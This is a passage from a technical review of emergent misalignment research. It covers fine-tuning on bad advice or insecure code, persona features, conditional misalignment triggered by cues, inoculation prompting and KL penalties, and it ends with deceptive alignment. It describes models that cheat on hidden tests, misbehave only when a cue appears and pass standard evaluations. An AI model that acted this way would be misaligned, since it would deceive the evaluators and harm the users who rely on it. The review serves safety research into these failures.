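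The effect also occurs outside code. Wang and colleagues wrote questions in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Every incorrect dataset produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave much the same results, so fine-tuning can't cause the effect simply by erasing safety training.

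A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only on medical questions, or to behave badly in general. Both programs fit the training examples. Developers would want neither, but the narrow one does far less damage. Researchers can train and measure both, which they can't do with most of the competing programs considered so far.

### Training the narrow program on purpose

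In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

The first attempt to confine the misbehaviour to medicine was to mix in good advice from other domains. The model still became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. Removing the broad misbehaviour took about twelve good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

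What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities for the next word differ and is zero when they agree. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)+\beta\cdot D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{original model, model }\theta\ \text{on other domains}\big)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. If β was too low, the general solution could still be present in a weakened form. The model seemed narrow, but multiplying its trained parameters by a constant brought the broad misbehaviour back. Soligo and colleagues analysed only solutions where this didn't happen.

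They trained a narrow and a general solution in each of three ways, always at layer 24. The simplest was a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to the network's activations. The other two used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), one with rank 1 and the other with rank 32. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction, and the rank limits how many independent directions that correction can use.

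### Which solution is cheaper

Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency of the narrow and general solutions by scaling the trained parameters up and down and measuring the loss on the medical training data at each norm. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's. Varma and colleagues used a similar notion of efficiency to explain why a network stops using its table of memorised sums.

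To compare stability, they added noise to the parameters x:

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x+\varepsilon y$$

Here y is random and orthogonal to x, and ε is the noise level. If y has the same norm as x, the total norm stays the same and only the direction changes. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three set-ups. In singular learning theory's terms, this suggests that the general solution lies in a broader basin, although the test doesn't measure the coefficient λ.

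They also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty, and continued training on the medical data. The models reverted to the general solution, so the starting point isn't the only reason gradient descent misses the narrow one.

The general solution also changed the model's outputs about twice as much as the narrow one, measured by KL divergence from the original chat model. This was true even on medical questions, where the penalty didn't apply. Soligo and colleagues suggest that misalignment may occupy a direction that is unusually effective at changing the network's later computation.

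Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, later looked for a narrow solution without any penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and no run stayed clearly better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. All the runs may have reached the same solution, so this shows only that changing the schedule isn't an easy way to get a narrow one.

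### Why being bad everywhere fits better

"Be bad" might be simpler than "be bad if the question is medical" because it has no condition. A commenter on the work of Soligo and colleagues was surprised that the general rule also fitted the medical data better, since every training question is medical, so both rules prescribe the same behaviour on the training data.

One of the researchers replied that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and that the loss punishes rare failures heavily. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90 when it recognises the question, which happens 98% of the time, and 0.01 otherwise. Its average loss is

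$$0.98\log_2\frac{1}{0.90}+0.02\log_2\frac{1}{0.01}\approx 0.28\ \text{bits}$$

A general model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.85 has a loss of only 0.23 bits, although the narrow model gives that answer a higher probability on average. Soligo and colleagues had not yet tested this hypothesis. The commenter doubted it because language models recognise medical questions very well and could treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming bad at everything else.

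Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so a model could reproduce the advice by adopting the same instruction. A conditional version would be longer. The commenter also observed that changing a model's personality generally takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, which requires the model to learn how its outputs should depend on its inputs.

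Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers, so the instruction behind the data can't be the whole explanation. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer. They took the result as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

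This agrees with the accounting for shared parts. Written from scratch, a program that is malicious about politics, money and dinner guests would surely be longer than one that only gets medicine wrong. But a pretrained model has read about malicious people and can already imitate them. If M is the pretrained model, the relevant lengths are

$$\ell(\text{narrow}\mid M)=\ell(\text{bad}\mid M)+\ell(\text{condition}\mid M,\text{bad})$$

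for a narrow program that reuses the general one. When every training question is medical, no example favours the condition, so its extra bits are wasted. The street map made the intended routine cheap in the delivery program, and here the contents of pretraining make an unwanted program cheap in the same way.

### Characters learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues looked for what the model reuses by training a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, so its features mostly reflect what the model learned in pretraining. They then checked which of its 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers, and steered the model along the 1,000 that increased most to see which affected misalignment.

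The strongest feature was the "toxic persona" feature, which in pretraining text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour. Several other strong features were related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes referred to morally questionable characters in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona.

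Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters that make such answers more likely, and the model also takes on the rest of those characters' behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

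This is good evidence that the general solution reuses existing parts, but "be bad in general" is too simple a description of it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The further a prompt was from the centre, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil didn't show this pattern consistently.

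Li and colleagues also changed the format of datasets while keeping their content, turning bad medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when they moved advice or chat data into code format, and the format changed which direction the model used. In the Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

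So bad datasets probably don't all produce the same evil character. The efficiency comparison doesn't require that they do, since it compared solutions to the same medical dataset. But Soligo and colleagues' result may not carry over to datasets in other formats, and the difference between misbehaving "here" and misbehaving "everywhere" is a matter of degree.

### Leaps from harmless data

The training data need not contain anything harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, from December 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on innocuous personal details that together fit one notorious historical figure. When a prompt used the same distinctive format as the training questions, the model took on that figure's identity and became broadly misaligned. Here too, one character that the model had already learned explained all the examples.

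Training on unpopular tastes can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues used an existing dataset in which the assistant expresses odd preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In a Qwen model, the direction this dataset produced had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the one from bad medical advice. These tastes are harmless, but characters in pretraining text who have them may tend to have other unpleasant traits.

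Sometimes the trait that spreads is only a nuisance. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of a chatbot that earned reward for metaphors about creatures while playing a "nerdy" persona. The chatbot then began mentioning goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

### When good examples teach a condition

Correct examples from other domains count against the rule "be bad everywhere", but not against "be bad everywhere if the prompt resembles the bad examples". The second rule takes more bits to describe, but adding these examples to the training data gives it a large enough advantage in fit to outweigh the extra length. Dubiński and colleagues found models that behave according to the second rule, passing the usual tests but giving misaligned answers to general questions that contained a cue from the bad data.

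| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions that mention fish or the sea |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer must be a Python string |
| insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | close to 0% | 0.41% when the answer must be a Python string |
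| insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | close to 0% | 7.1% when the question mentions teaching |

The last row revises the original finding about the control dataset, at least for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect. In all four cases, the models still learned something broader than the narrow program. A model that had learned only to poison fish recipes would not be expected to give misaligned answers about boredom on a fishing trip.

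The amount of good data needed to make a model look aligned varies widely. GPT-4o looked aligned without the cue even when 90% of its data was insecure code, but Soligo and colleagues still saw broad misalignment when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. This is likely because code looks very different from chat, which makes the condition easy to learn, while medical advice looks much like other advice.

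Training on correct data afterwards can also reduce the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and almost completely removed the misalignment with 35 training steps of four examples each, using either secure code or correct health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. In its experiments, models also seemed to recover almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

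### Changing the instructions

In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction that describes or requests the bad behaviour. A helpful assistant that follows instructions would already give the bad answers to such prompts, so learning them requires less change to its character. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls this the leading defence against emergent misalignment, but adds that the misbehaviour returns if the instruction is put back in the prompt after training.

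The instruction can also create unintended triggers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious assistant. It then misbehaved under some harmless instructions too, such as one to be truthful. After training on the dataset about the historical figure, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could make the model take on that figure's persona. When they trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, restoring the training instruction produced about 12% misaligned answers if the model had written the trivia answers itself, and about 22% if another model had written them.

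*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to a stage before fine-tuning. In one comparison, this lowered misalignment from 49% to 21% in the domain of the bad data and from 41% to 17% outside it. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better within that domain and about equally well outside it.

### Which penalties help

An obvious idea is to regularise the fine-tuning more strongly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this on five models from different families. They plotted the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain against the rate in another domain, after converting each rate with the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The points for a given pair of domains fell close to a line:

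$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Changing the weight decay or the LoRA rank mostly moved a model along the line, so that it spread the behaviour less only because it had learned it less well. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope b differed by at most 0.13 across the weight-decay settings. This makes sense if the general solution already has the smaller norm, because a penalty on large weights then does not favour the narrow one.

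Restricting training to a few layers did change the slope. After training on medical advice, the slope for advice on home repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Updating the last three gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains, but the choice of layers made little difference to how far flattery spread. Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why depth matters for unsafe advice.

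Penalties on changes in behaviour have had clearer success. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character that influences how it behaves under every instruction. In 120 fine-tuned models, a behaviour tended to spread less if its training instruction moved the model further from this default (average correlation 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). They then added a KL penalty on changes to the model's behaviour when it has no special instruction.

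In a test of the penalty, Qwen3-4B was trained to write code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. Without the penalty, it cheated about 69% of the time whether or not it had the training instruction. With the penalty, it cheated 74% of the time under the training instruction but 11% under other instructions.

In reinforcement learning, where the model had to discover how to cheat, the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55%, depending on the instruction, to at most 0.2%. With the penalty, the model solved 44% of the problems under the training instruction, compared with 45% without it and 38% before training. An ordinary KL penalty under the training instruction also stopped the cheating, but accuracy rose to only 41%. These differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence that the new penalty preserves more of the accuracy gain is weaker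 than the evidence that it prevents cheating.

Like the penalty Soligo and colleagues used, this one adds information about how the model should behave on inputs where the training data don't determine the right behaviour. It works because someone knows that the original model's behaviour on those inputs was acceptable. A penalty of this kind could keep a model honest only if the original model was already honest on the relevant questions.

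### An openly bad character and a feigned goal

The fine-tuning examples in emergent misalignment experiments are openly bad, so they favour characters who behave badly in plain view. A deceptively aligned agent would give good answers throughout training, so these experiments don't show that pretending to have a goal requires little extra complexity. Pretraining text contains schemers as well as ordinary villains, which may mean that pretending adds less complexity than it would if a model had to learn it from scratch, but none of the experiments measures how much it adds.

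Models with conditional misalignment look more like deceptive agents, since they pass standard tests and misbehave elsewhere. But cues such as fish and Python strings trigger the misbehaviour because they resemble the bad examples, and nothing suggests that the models are waiting for training to end. A developer who relies on standard tests could still miss either kind of model. Looking inside the model might help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while their tests still showed no misalignment.

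The efficiency comparison would be hard to repeat for a model that only pretends to have the intended goal. Soligo and colleagues could train the narrow solution because it behaves differently from the general one on general questions, where a penalty could separate them. Training has no such questions that separate a competent deceptive agent from the intended one.
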